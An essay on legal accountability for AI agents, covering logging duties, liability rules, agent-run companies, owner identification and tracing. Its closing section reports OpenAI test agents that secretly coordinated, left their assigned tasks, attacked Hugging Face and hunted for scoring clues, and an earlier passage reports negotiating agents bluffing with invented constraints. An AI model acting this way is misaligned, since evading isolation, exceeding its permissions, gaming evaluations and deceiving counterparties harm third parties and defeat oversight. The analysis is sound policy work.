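The EU's AI Act will make some logs compulsory. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and that the logs help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says they must keep them for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

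These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The law firm Cooley says that regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

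The Act requires much less than the ten fields above. It lists required fields only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The rule on logs doesn't mention agent instances, parent events or delegation chains. A company could presumably comply with a log that traced none of its agents' actions to a person, as long as the log was good enough for monitoring risks.

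The invoice batch probably wouldn't be covered, because paying suppliers isn't one of the listed fields. An agent that screened job applicants would be covered, but the evidence could be split, because providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control, as datenschutz notizen explains. An investigator may need both sets of logs and a shared identifier to match them. Six months is also short for a dispute over money, because in many countries a supplier has years to sue over an unpaid invoice.

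### Storage, privacy and the temptation to log what is easy

Storing the events themselves takes little space. At a kilobyte each, the 2,000 actions in the invoice case would take up two megabytes. The billion or so decisions that agents made on Anthropic's internal platform in August 2026 would need about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Saving everything each agent had read would take far more storage. If each of those billion decisions came with 400 kilobytes of context, a month's records would need 400 terabytes, and six months' would need 2.4 petabytes. Most of this would be repetition, because an agent's context at one step contains nearly everything from the step before. A company can save each document once and refer to it in the log by its hash.

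Privacy is a harder problem. A detailed record of the sub-agents also shows what the clerk asked for, how long the clerk took to approve requests and which ones the clerk refused. A manager could use it to rate the clerk's work, a purpose unrelated to finding a forged letter. The law firm Steptoe notes that the AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system. That requirement doesn't limit what a manager may do with the log, but the company could limit it by letting managers open individual records only after a complaint or for a planned audit.

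The logs may also contain other people's data, such as suppliers' letters. Mih and colleagues recommend that companies register only a hash with the outside service and keep the contents under their own control. This works well for a long letter, but a hash of something short, such as an account number, offers less protection because someone can hash every possible number until one matches. Once the company deletes a letter, the hash can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine but can't restore the text. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and restricted access, but concede that they haven't shown which of these would leave enough evidence for an audit.

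Metrics also give companies an incentive to raise the score without improving the records. The company in the invoice case could declare its 500 unlogged web searches irrelevant and raise its completeness from 56 to 70 per cent without tracing any more actions. Or it could start logging 3,000 trivial steps, such as opening a page or scrolling down, each with a perfect chain. That would bring its score to 80 per cent, or 4,400 of 5,500 actions, without telling it anything more about its payments. An auditor can prevent both by deciding in advance which kinds of action count and by requiring a separate score for payments and changes of bank details.

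A company may also prefer to have no record at all, because the log that helps it find its mistake could also help the supplier's lawyer prove that a sub-agent accepted a forged letter without checking it. Mih and colleagues admit that their design does nothing about a party that refuses to record its own actions. Better technology won't remove a company's reason to keep poor records as long as the company loses more from a damaging log than from a missing one.

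## The case for holding an organisation liable whichever agent acted

Under the liability view, the company would have to pay for whatever harm its agents do, so losing the log would no longer save it money. Keeping a good log would help it correct the fault before the next batch and show that the model vendor should share the cost.

Supporters of this view think an injured party should never have to identify which agent was at fault, because outsiders can't see into the company's systems and had no say in how it set them up. The company chose how many sub-agents to run and what they could access, and it keeps the savings when they work well. If it has to pay for all the harm they do, it will build whatever tracing is worth having, without a regulator prescribing what its logs must record.

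The supplier in the invoice case already has this protection, because its contract entitles it to the $50,000 whichever agent paid the forger.

### Four rules and a leaked passport

Many people harmed by an agent have no contract with the company running it. Suppose sub-agent 07 also answered the forger's letter and attached the company's scan of the supplier owner's passport. The forger used it to borrow $8,000 in the owner's name, which she had to repay. She has no contract with the company herself, although her firm does.

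She could sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under California's general rule, as described in the Legislature's 2025 analysis of a bill on AI harms, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. She would have to show that a careful company would have acted differently, perhaps by keeping passports away from agents that read outside mail. She wouldn't have to identify sub-agent 07, because the carelessness was in how the company set up all 20. But she would need evidence about that set-up, and the company has most of it.

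Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If a human clerk had carelessly sent the passport, the passport's owner could hold the company liable without identifying the clerk. Sub-agents are not employees, so a court would have to extend the rule to them or treat their acts as the company's own. The company might also argue that answering letters was not part of clearing invoices. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, think that vague instructions weaken this argument, because an agent's prompt may define the scope of its work, and a company that gives an agent a broad task takes the risk of how the agent carries it out.

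Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay however careful it was. The owner would only have to show that one of the company's agents sent the scan and that she lost money as a result. The law mostly reserves this rule for particular dangers, such as wild animals and defective products, and applying it to everyone who uses an agent would be a large extension. The company would sometimes pay for harm that no sensible precaution could have prevented. If those payments came to more than the agents saved, the company would stop using agents for that work, and supporters would consider that the right result.

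Joint and several liability applies when more than one party is liable for the same loss. Suppose a court finds the company 75 per cent at fault and the model vendor 25 per cent. The owner can collect all $8,000 from the company, which can then claim $2,000 from the vendor. If the vendor is bankrupt, the company bears that $2,000 and the owner loses nothing.

### What each rule is worth as a deterrent

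Suppose the company could prevent $30,000 of expected harm to other people by spending $20,000 a year checking outside letters. The precaution is worth taking, but a company that cares only about its own costs will compare the $20,000 with the compensation it expects to pay.

| Rule | What the injured party has to prove | Chance of proving it | Value of the precaution to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
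| Strict liability | The company's agents caused the harm | 80% | $24,000 |
| Negligence | The company's agents caused the harm, and the company was careless | 40% | $12,000 |

The company takes the precaution only under strict liability. The percentages are invented, but the chance of a successful claim can't be higher under negligence, which requires proof of carelessness as well as proof that the company's agents caused the harm.

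The 80 per cent chance of linking the harm to the company matters as much as the choice of rule. If injured people could make that link only 60 per cent of the time, the precaution would be worth $18,000 to the company, which would skip it even under strict liability. The break-even point is two-thirds. Injured people therefore still need to identify the firm under strict liability, even though they no longer need to identify the instance.

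It also gives the company mixed motives. The company gains from tracing its agents internally, because that helps it prevent the next loss, but it saves $3,000 in expected compensation for every ten percentage points by which it reduces an outsider's chance of tracing them. This seriously weakens the claim that liability alone will produce good tracing. A company might number every instance in its private log but have the agents deal with strangers anonymously.

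Courts could raise damages to make up for the cases that nobody links to the company. If four in five are linked, awarding $1.25 for each dollar of harm restores the full $30,000. But a court would need to know how many cases went unlinked, and it never sees those cases.

Liability also deters less when the harm could exceed what the company owns. Suppose the $30,000 of expected harm is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $30 million disaster, and the company has $1 million. It can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $1,000, and no liability rule would make it worthwhile for the company to spend $20,000. For opaque systems that companies use on a large scale, Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance or pooled compensation funds, which would at least pay the victims.

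### What courts and legislatures have decided

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare for bereaved relatives afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay, denying that it was liable for what the chatbot had told him. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, understood this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

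The passenger didn't have to show which copy of the chatbot had answered him. But the tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate; it did not apply strict liability. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the case concerned one chatbot on the airline's own website.

California has barred a similar defence since 1 January 2026, when AB 316 took effect. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI can't escape a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under that rule, the company in the passport case couldn't defend itself against the owner's claim by saying that sub-agent 07 decided on its own to attach the scan.

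Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which contains the rule, still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The company could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen such a reply, or that the vendor was more to blame. AB 316 doesn't create strict liability, so the owner would still have to prove a lack of ordinary care or find another ground for her claim. In the deterrence example, the statute might raise the 40 per cent somewhat, but not to 80.

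The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers and certain other businesses liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) reports that it covers software and AI, and that courts will presume a defect in some situations. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. According to Mondaq's *Radical changes to Europe's product liability rules adopted*, courts will be able to order the disclosure of evidence once a claim is plausible. A person injured by an agent could therefore gain access to its logs before being able to prove anything from them.

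The directive wouldn't help anyone in the invoice case, though. It covers damage to natural persons, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) explains, so the supplier's firm couldn't claim. The owner is a natural person, but she would probably fail too, because she lost only money and the directive compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data. It is also aimed at those who make and sell a product, and the company only used one. Gervais and Nay note that the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume causation in some AI cases. A person with a claim against a company that only uses agents must therefore rely mainly on national law.

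### When agents from several firms form a chain

All three legal texts are easiest to apply when one company is responsible for one system. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that rules assuming this arrangement fail once agents from different firms start recruiting one another.

Suppose the orchestrator in the invoice case sends the forged letter to a verification agent built by a second firm. That agent consults a company-register agent built by a third, which finds that the supplier exists. The verification agent reports the letter as "verified", and sub-agent 07 changes the bank details. Each answer is defensible, and no human chose this combination of agents.

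Srinivasan considers three legal doctrines that might apply. In product liability, the component-parts doctrine distinguishes whoever assembles a product from those who supply its parts. It presumes that someone chose the parts before selling the product, but here the agents chose one another during the task. A court would have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer had "assembled" a product from parts it had never heard of. Vicarious liability requires a principal who authorised the work, and the company neither authorised nor knew about the third firm's agent. AB 316 stops all three firms from blaming the AI, but doesn't settle which of them has to pay.

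The remaining doctrine is joint liability for a shared wrong. To divide fault between the firms, a court needs to know what each agent told the next, and most systems don't record this. Srinivasan considers the lack of such records the central problem.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find a similar assumption in the EU's AI Act, which gives separate duties to model providers, system providers and deployers as if their roles were clearly distinct. They argue that agents widen the existing gaps between what these parties know.

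Srinivasan's argument is convincing about the second and third firms, but less so about the company that started the chain. That company gave an orchestrator a task and let it decide whom to consult. Gervais and Nay point out that an agent's unpredictability has never been a complete defence for its principal, since human agents surprise their principals too. A strict rule could make the company pay for any harm done in the course of its task and leave it to recover what it can from the other firms. The injured person would then need to find only one firm.

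Srinivasan proposes something close to this. Lawmakers could presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise, or they could impose joint and several liability or divide liability by fault. In the invoice case, the presumption seems to suit the deployer better than the developer, because the deployer decided what the agents could read and change. Srinivasan would also require a record of every handoff between agents and an identity linking each agent to its developer. Even if the victim doesn't have to trace which agent acted, the firms would still need those identities and records to divide liability among themselves.

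### A company that agents run

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run, so that a defendant already exists when something goes wrong. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their names, and a sale would take effect only once it appeared in a public register.

Each A-corp would have its own number and a secret digital key. The law would treat an act as the A-corp's only if it carried a certificate produced with that key or with a narrower token derived from the key. An orchestrator holding the main key could give one sub-agent a token to inspect settings and another a token to spend up to $100. A bank could check any of these tokens against a public registry in a fraction of a second.

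Certificates would simplify disputes over authority. An ordinary employer can sometimes avoid liability because an employee acted outside the job. An A-corp couldn't use this defence. Its sub-agents would have no legal existence apart from it, so anything a sub-agent did under a valid certificate would count as the A-corp's own act.

A court could seize the A-corp's money and computing power to compensate victims. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, like the shareholders of any company, but they would be personally liable if they had ordered the wrongdoing or been negligent in creating the agent. A court could also make them pay if they had given the A-corp too little money or mixed its funds with their own.

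Limited liability could leave some victims worse off than they are now. Suppose the company in the invoice case moved its 21 agents into an A-corp with $100,000, and the agents then leaked documents, costing strangers $300,000. If the law made the company directly liable for its agents, those strangers could claim against everything it owned. They might recover only a third of their losses from the A-corp, unless a judge held the company liable as its owner. Arbel and colleagues defend the limit partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, and they would accept a stricter rule if it proved necessary in practice.

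### The argument from competition for resources

Registered owners would provide thin identity, the link from an action to a human. Arbel and colleagues also claim that A-corps would provide thick identity, meaning each would come to behave like one actor with consistent goals, so the law could deter it.

The argument starts from the fact that an agent needs resources to pursue any goal, above all the computing power it runs on. If agents can hold resources only through an A-corp, the agent with the A-corp's main key has to be careful about sharing it. Another agent with different aims could spend all the A-corp's resources, and the first agent would have no legal remedy.

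In their example, one copy of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy holds the key and can't tell whether the Copenhagen copy would accept any flight or insist on its own. So it first lets the other copy research cars to the airport, then widens the permission as it becomes more confident that their goals overlap.

Some keyholders will misjudge this, and Arbel and colleagues expect their A-corps to waste their assets, run out of computing power and disappear. The surviving A-corps would be those whose controlling agents have compatible goals, so taking money from one would frustrate the agents best able to prevent further harm. Nobody would have to infer goals from a model's internal numbers or decide how many agents an A-corp contained.

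This is an ingenious way around the problem of counting agents, but the argument is incomplete when agents are short-lived. A sub-agent that runs for five minutes gains nothing from the A-corp being solvent next year, so it will act to protect that solvency only if its training or instructions lead it to. A-corps whose sub-agents do this might eventually outlast the others, but only because the others fail, and people harmed by the failed A-corps may find no assets left to claim.

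### Objections and replies

Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties can influence an agent whether or not it feels fear or pain, as long as it changes course when an action makes its goal harder to reach. They have put a simulation online in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. Even if models do respond there, a penalty that someone has just described is easier to react to than one that nobody mentions in the middle of a task.

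Another worry is that an agent might behave well only until it had enough power to stop doing so, and that an A-corp would help it gather that power. Arbel and colleagues answer that the authorities can see and confiscate registered assets, and that an agent with a lawful way to gain resources has less to gain by breaking the law. They also expect A-corps that profit from trade to help contain one that turned against everyone else. This last point is speculative, since the others might profit more by joining in.

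A-corps could also come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that someone will receive the profits of automation, and without A-corps it may well be a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and voters could exclude them from critical sectors.

A more practical difficulty is that an agent can cause harm without presenting a certificate. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials and buyers of illegal goods would rather not know a seller's. They would therefore require agents to act through A-corps for anything economically significant, and businesses to check that they do, much as banks check their customers. That should work for payments, because a bank can refuse one without a certificate. It would do less about an agent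 that logs in to a stranger's router with a default password, because the router doesn't require a certificate and, under their rule, an act without one isn't the A-corp's act.

Argentina may test part of the idea. On 29 May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to create companies run entirely by AI agents, which would pay from their own assets for harm the agents cause. In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, Arbel and colleagues approve of the liability rule but object that the bill provides no registry, keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim would have the right to sue without knowing which company to sue. The historian Yuval Noah Harari opposes the idea because legal personhood could give AI access to financial and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that it is better if they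 do so with registered names and assets a court can reach.

### Attribution without personhood

Gervais and Nay want to keep responsibility with humans and existing organisations. They argue that courts can decide whose act an AI's conduct counts as without deciding whether the AI is a legal person. US law already recognises contracts that software makes without a human reviewing them at the time. It also binds a company to a deal if the company led the other side to reasonably believe that its representative had authority to make it.

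The law treats animals similarly. A dog pursues goals and adapts to obstacles, but if it is known to be dangerous and bites someone, the law holds its keeper liable, and the dog's guilt is irrelevant. Gervais and Nay think the case for holding a human responsible is even clearer with AI, because people design an AI's objectives, unlike a dog's.

Two experiments tested whether AI agents behave in ways that the law has long treated as signs of intention, such as sticking to a goal when obstacles appear. In one, an agent had to build server software while the researchers introduced faults such as missing files and corrupted settings. In 50 trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the other, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and always reached a deal. They also invented budget limits and cost constraints that nobody had given them. Principals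 are generally liable for false statements that their agents make within their authority, and a company whose agent bluffs like this would have trouble claiming that it couldn't have expected the bluff.

These were controlled tests of two tasks. With little human direction, Claude Code built the tests, ran them and did the first evaluation of the results. They are reasonable evidence that agents pursue goals persistently and will bluff to reach them, but they don't show how often deployed agents do either.

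Gervais and Nay reject personhood for AI because it could shift blame away from the people in control, and because an AI facing a penalty could reappear as a different "person". The second objection is weaker against A-corps, because their registered owners and assets would stay in place. The two proposals are also more similar than their names suggest. The legal person in an A-corp is the company, not the model, and Gervais and Nay note that several US states already let AI systems operate limited liability companies without continuous human oversight.

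The main disagreement is whether taking resources from agents would prevent harm that their principals can't prevent. Arbel and colleagues compare holding only principals liable to punishing Walmart, but not the employee, for an employee's murderous rampage. The comparison holds only if agents respond to the threat of losing resources as employees respond to the threat of prison, and nobody has yet shown that deployed agents do. Attributing every agent's actions to the company doesn't depend on that assumption, and it lets victims claim against everything the company owns, so it seems the safer rule for now. A public registry of owners would be useful under either approach.

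Attribution only works if the victim can find the principal. Gervais and Nay would let courts draw adverse inferences against a company that controls a system and can't reconstruct what it did, so a missing log would count against the company. But someone must first name the company as the defendant, and an agent that deals with a stranger online may leave no sign of whose it is.

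## Must an agent's owner be identifiable in advance, or only after harm?

Suppose a badly configured agent requests prices from a supplier's online catalogue thousands of times a minute, until customers can't use the site. The supplier can see every request but not whose agent is making them. Under advance registration, the supplier could have refused the agent's requests until it showed an ID that leads to its owner. Under tracing on request, the agent could have stayed anonymous, and someone would look for its owner only after the supplier complained.

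Registration gives whoever deals with an agent some assurance while they can still refuse. Chan and colleagues compare it with the identity checks on ride-hailing drivers, without which some passengers would never get into the car. Supporters of tracing reply that most agents never harm anyone, so a register would mainly be an ongoing record of what innocent people's agents do. Tracing can also reach owners who never registered.

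### How a model vendor could trace an agent

The supplier sees what the agent does but not the account behind it. The model vendor sees the account and every call to its model, but has no idea that one of those calls belongs to the agent that is slowing down the catalogue. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose connecting the two with a marker that the agent itself carries from one to the other. In the catalogue case, it would work like this:

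1. The supplier reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body adds a product with a unique code, say "valve 7T4Q19", to the catalogue and notes when the agent reads it.
3. It sends the code to each participating vendor and asks for a search of the minutes around that time.
4. A vendor that finds the code in a model call has found the session and the account it belongs to.

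The vendor can then warn the owner, slow the agent down or suspend the account. It can also give the owner's details to the authorised body, which would need a legal basis to demand them. The vendor runs the search itself, so the authorised body doesn't read unrelated customers' sessions.

If the agent accepts messages, the authorised body can send it the marker. Otherwise the body has to guess where the agent will go next and leave the marker there. If the guess is wrong, there is no match, so the body loses time but accuses nobody.

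Chocron and colleagues concede that investigators can already find an owner by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders, much as Hugging Face and OpenAI had to combine separate investigations after the July 2026 attack. The researchers worry about the number of cases, because each one currently needs its own investigation across several organisations.

An exact code can get lost if a voice agent mishears it or another agent summarises a page before passing it to the model. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers based on meaning and style. For example, a telephone caller might sound angry, keep returning to one topic and have a particular habit of speech. Many callers do one of these things, but few do all of them in the same few minutes. The authorised body picks several such properties at random and keeps the choice secret from the agent's owner. The vendor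 then uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise the properties, to find sessions that contain most of them.

### Match rates and false matches

The researchers recovered every exact code they placed in conversations and in hacking exercises, as one would expect from a text search, since nothing altered the codes before they reached the model. When a language model first extracted the content of web pages, the visible codes for which they report results still got through more than 60 per cent of the time.

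Combinations of properties are a harder test. The researchers planted five properties in each marked session and counted a match if the classifier found at least three in a conversation, or at least four in the other two settings.

| Setting | Marked sessions matched | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Unmarked sessions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | About 200,000 |
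| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

The hacking result is the weakest because it appears to rest on only 28 marked sessions, of which 27 matched. In both the hacking and web tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier may have done well partly because it had more text to work with. A small language model generated all the conversations, and none of the tests used a vendor's real logs.

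A false-match rate of 1.5 per cent sounds low, but it applies to every session that was running at the time. The expected number of false matches is the rate multiplied by the number of sessions:

| Sessions in the search period | False matches at 1.5% | False matches at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1,500 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 2,000 |

The last column comes from a stricter test on conversations, which required six of nine properties and found only 79 per cent of the marked sessions. With 100,000 sessions running, the vendor would get a list of about 200 innocent sessions and, four times in five, the right one. A session picked at random from that list would have less than a 0.5 per cent chance of being the right one. To expect fewer than one false match, the vendor would need a false-match rate below one in 100,000. Searching several vendors' logs would add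 each vendor's false matches to the list.

Repeating the test with a fresh set of properties would help. If the errors were independent, three rounds at 1.5 per cent would cut the expected false matches among 100,000 sessions from 1,500 to about 0.3, and the right session would pass all three about 90 per cent of the time. But a long and varied session probably matches many combinations, so the errors wouldn't be fully independent. The agent would also have to stay running for all three rounds.

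Exact codes largely avoid the problem, because a long random code practically never turns up by chance, however many sessions are running. Chocron and colleagues recommend them for owners who aren't trying to hide, which would include the owner of the catalogue agent. For other owners, they describe the result as a ranked list for an abuse team to review. That seems the right use, and a vendor shouldn't suspend an account, let alone name its holder, just because it appears on the list.

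### What a vendor cannot trace

The protocol covers only agents that call a model through a vendor. If the owner runs the model on their own computers, no vendor has a log to search. A vendor has to keep logs that link each call to an account, search them honestly when an authorised body asks, and not tip off the owner. A victim who doesn't know which vendor to ask depends on all of them taking part.

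To plant a marker, the authorised body also has to reach the agent while it is still running. In the invoice case, all 20 sub-agents had shut down before the supplier asked for its money, so it would have been too late. However, by Chocron and colleagues' definition, any passage the agent has read can serve as an exact marker if it is long enough and unique within the search period. A victim who kept a copy of an unusual email to the agent could presumably ask for a search afterwards, if the vendor still had the log.

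A successful trace leads to an account. If the account belongs to a company with thousands of staff, the company needs its own records to find out which employee started the agent. If the vendor accepted a made-up name, the trace may go no further than the account. Tracing on request can therefore reach owners who never registered their agents, but only if they identified themselves to a vendor beforehand.

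The privacy advantage is also smaller than its supporters suggest. The approach needs no register of agents, but the vendor has to keep a record of what its customers' agents read and wrote, which could reveal far more than a list of owners. The privacy risk depends on how long the vendor keeps the record and who can demand a search.

### Splitting the link between two agencies

In a design that He and colleagues describe for China, the owner registers in advance, but the services that deal with the agent don't learn who the owner is. The design is called split-knowledge binding because two government agencies each hold half of the link between agent and person.

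| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's name and a reference number | Any record of the person's agents |
| State Information Center | The same reference number and the person's agents | The person's name |
| Services the agent uses | Proof that a verified person is behind the agent, and a record of its calls | The name and the reference number |

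A person proves their identity to the ministry once, with a face check, and then links each agent to the resulting credential at the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency. For a company, the check uses the national register of organisations instead.

To find an owner, a legal authority orders the State Information Center to hand over the agent's reference number, then orders the ministry to say whose number it is. Even during the trace, neither agency sees both which agent is involved and who owns it. To start this process, the supplier with the overloaded catalogue would have to persuade an authority to take up its case.

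Nothing technical stops the two agencies from colluding to identify the owner of any linked agent. The safeguards are legal and procedural, and both agencies belong to one state that can compel them. Each agency may log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to check a whole trace, and the owner isn't told about the trace. In their paper, He and colleagues acknowledge all this but argue that the split still has value because a thief or corrupt official at one agency gets only half the link, and an improper trace has to go through both agencies and can leave records at each.

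A cryptographic scheme could require several independent key-holders to cooperate before anyone learned a person's name. The lead author and his colleagues accept that this would resist abuse better, but it would mean rebuilding the national identity service. They think their own design is defensible only where courts actually constrain the tracing authority, and they decline to judge whether China meets that condition. Their account deserves some caution because the lead author runs a company that owns part of the joint venture operating the system.

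The design also has weaknesses when one person runs many agents. All of a person's agents share one reference number, so the State Information Center can build a profile that contains everything the person has linked but not their name. Sub-agents can share their parent's secret key, in which case their signatures don't show which one acted. Because the face check happens only once, one paid stand-in could link any number of agents for someone else.

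### What China has adopted

The ministry's identity service for people is already operating under rules that took effect in July 2025. He and colleagues report only internal testing of the agent layer, but they wrote before its public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026. Linking an agent would be voluntary under present law, although services could refuse unlinked agents.

China has published its first national standards for connecting AI agents. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that the seven standards cover identity codes and identity management, among other subjects, and that agents in key industries received more than 2,000 codes at a conference in Beijing. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (Ma) counts eight standards and calls them "guiding technical documents". *China designing identity management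 system for AI agents* (News, 2026) reports that state television described the aim as a unified identity framework for all agents.

Lin and Zhang call the codes unique and traceable but don't mention splitting the link across two agencies. The standards therefore show that China wants agents to be identifiable, but they aren't evidence that it has adopted split-knowledge binding.

### A quota of five without a name

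A service that mainly wants to stop one person from posing as thousands may not need a way to find the owner's name. Chan and colleagues mention that an agent could reveal only that a real person is responsible for it. A personhood credential would do this. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that each applicant is a real person and gives them one credential. The issuer signs the credential without seeing its final version, so it can't recognise the credential later and track its use.

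A rate-limited anonymous credential adds a quota. The credential contains a secret that only its holder has. For each agent, the holder's software combines this secret with the name of the service, the date and a slot number, and turns them into a tag:

tag = F(secret, service, date, slot)

The function F always gives the same tag for the same inputs, but without the secret nobody can tell which tags belong to the same person. The software also sends the service a zero-knowledge proof that the tag comes from a valid credential and a permitted slot, without revealing the secret or the slot.

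Suppose a ticket seller allows each person five agents a day, and Ana tries to send six on 7 October.

| Agent | Slot | Tag | Ticket seller's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8C1F | Admits it |
| 2 | 2 | A907 | Admits it |
| 3 | 3 | 51DE | Admits it |
| 4 | 4 | E36B | Admits it |
| 5 | 5 | 2F74 | Admits it |
| 6 | 3 again | 51DE | Refuses it, because the tag is already on its list |

Ana can't use slot 6, because her software can't prove that 6 lies between 1 and 5. Reusing any of those five slots would repeat a tag. The next day, all her tags change and she can send five more agents. Another website would receive different tags, so the two sites couldn't find her by comparing lists. Even the ticket seller doesn't know that the first five agents belong to one person.

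With this much privacy, the ticket seller can't ban Ana if agent 2 misbehaves, because it can't recognise her other agents. It could instead require one lasting pseudonym per person. That would let it count her agents and ban them all, but it would also link all her visits to the site. Neither version reveals Ana's name, so neither helps a victim who wants compensation.

The quota also counts agents admitted per day, not agents running at once. If the clerk's orchestrator and 20 sub-agents each needed a slot, the service would admit five and refuse the rest, even if all 21 were doing honest work. Companies would need larger quotas, or permission for an orchestrator to use one credential for its whole batch.

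Quotas would have the most effect where people can now create identities freely. On Moltbook, a limit of five agents per owner would have kept the 17,000 owners to 85,000 agents instead of 1.5 million. But people could still rent out their slots, and someone with credentials from three issuers could run 15 agents unless the issuers could detect duplicates.

### Who bears the harm

Identification can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that even the threat of losing anonymity can endanger people, deter whistleblowers and discourage new ideas. Suppose an employee uses an agent to send a journalist evidence of fraud. If the agent's ID leads to her name, her employer could find her through a leak or a cooperative official. A promise to disclose names only for serious crimes may not reassure her much, because governments have often extended surveillance powers to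 lesser matters, as He and colleagues note.

IDs can also help attackers choose targets. Chan and colleagues point out that leaked activity logs would show which users are worth attacking and which services their agents visit, so an attacker would know where to plant instructions. For example, a list of the agents that pay a company's suppliers would be useful to a forger.

Hiding an owner's name only partly protects their privacy. Services can compare their records of an agent that uses the same public identifier everywhere, and the agent's actions may reveal who owns it. He et al. give the example of an agent that books one household's appointments. Their design also lets the authorities cut off all of a person's agents without learning the person's name. They call this a pseudonymous kill switch and haven't settled what appeal the person would have.

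Anonymity makes it easy for one person to pose as many. Chan and colleagues cite a man who generated music, created fake accounts to stream it and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars. A quota on accounts per person might have made the fraud much harder without revealing anyone's name, but someone would still have to find him to get the money back.

Whether an owner should be identifiable in advance therefore depends on what the agent is doing. The case for advance identification is strong for a $50,000 payment, because the bank already has to know its customer and the money may be gone before a trace is finished. Registration seems excessive for reading a public catalogue, since the supplier can block or slow the requests while a vendor looks for the owner. A quota without names seems best for publishing opinions or contacting journalists, because it limits mass impersonation without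 creating a list of speakers.

### Evidence that would settle each case

These are judgements, and measurements could overturn them for any given kind of action. The most useful measurement would be how often tracing identifies the responsible person before the harm becomes permanent. If vendors found the owner in 80 per cent of payment frauds but took two days, and banks could recover the money only within hours, tracing would help victims sue but would not stop the loss. If the same two days were enough to end a catalogue overload cheaply, registering owners in advance would add little in that case.

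Registration should be tested separately, because fraudsters may have stand-ins register for them. Banks could require agent IDs for some groups of customers and not for others, then compare fraud losses. They should also count the honest customers who gave up on registering and the people harmed by leaked or misused records. A fair comparison would weigh these numbers against the number of innocent account holders that vendors exposed through false matches.

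He and colleagues have promised to report how much misuse they observe after launch and how often authorities use the trace, although they set no date and some figures may stay secret. They admit that a count of zero could mean the system deters misuse, is too new, or has hardly any users. The number of traces would be more informative alongside the number of complaints and the share that led to someone who could remedy the harm.

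## Can responsibility be divided when many agents act together?

Knowing who owns a group of agents doesn't show which of them caused a harm. Supporters of the identity and records views expect that an investigator with enough identifiers and logs can find the responsible instance. Supporters of the liability view expect that search to fail when agents act together, because the harm may come from many agents that each made little difference. They would make the organisation pay without waiting for the investigation to finish.

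The invoice case is a weak test of this disagreement, since only two sub-agents did the damage and a good log would show both. A much harder test came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later helped to investigate. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve by the permitted method, and they seem mainly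 to have been looking for clues about how OpenAI would score the test.

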